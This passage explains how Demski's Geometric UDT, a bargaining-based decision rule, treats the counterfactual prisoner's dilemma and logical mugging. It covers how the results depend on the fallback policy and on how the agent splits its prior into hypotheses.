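The same rule gives different answers in the two games with a logical coin. Suppose "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses, and the fallback is to refuse. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, always paying gains $9,900 under both hypotheses, so the agent pays. In the logical mugging, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return under the hypothesis that the digit is even, so the agent refuses. In the toy example, Demski used a fallback of $0 for each case. If the fallback is instead the updating policy, the agent can keep its $500 in the losing case. Any payment would leave it worse off in that case, so it refuses all five.

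Demski acknowledges that hypotheses with exactly opposite interests can block a bargain. If one always loses what the other gains, the product is zero at best. The rule then gives the agent no reason to prefer a policy over the fallback, even if that policy benefits every other hypothesis. He suggests that the agent might only need the agreement of a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

The outcome also depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both parities of the digit, with a probability of 1/2 for each, paying in the logical mugging has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays. Demski offers a version that weights each hypothesis by its probability, to make the result depend less on the division. This doesn't help in the mugging, because paying still loses $100 under a separate hypothesis that the digit is even, however little weight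 that hypothesis has. An agent that uses Geometric UDT therefore has to decide which mathematical facts get separate hypotheses before it can work out whether to pay.
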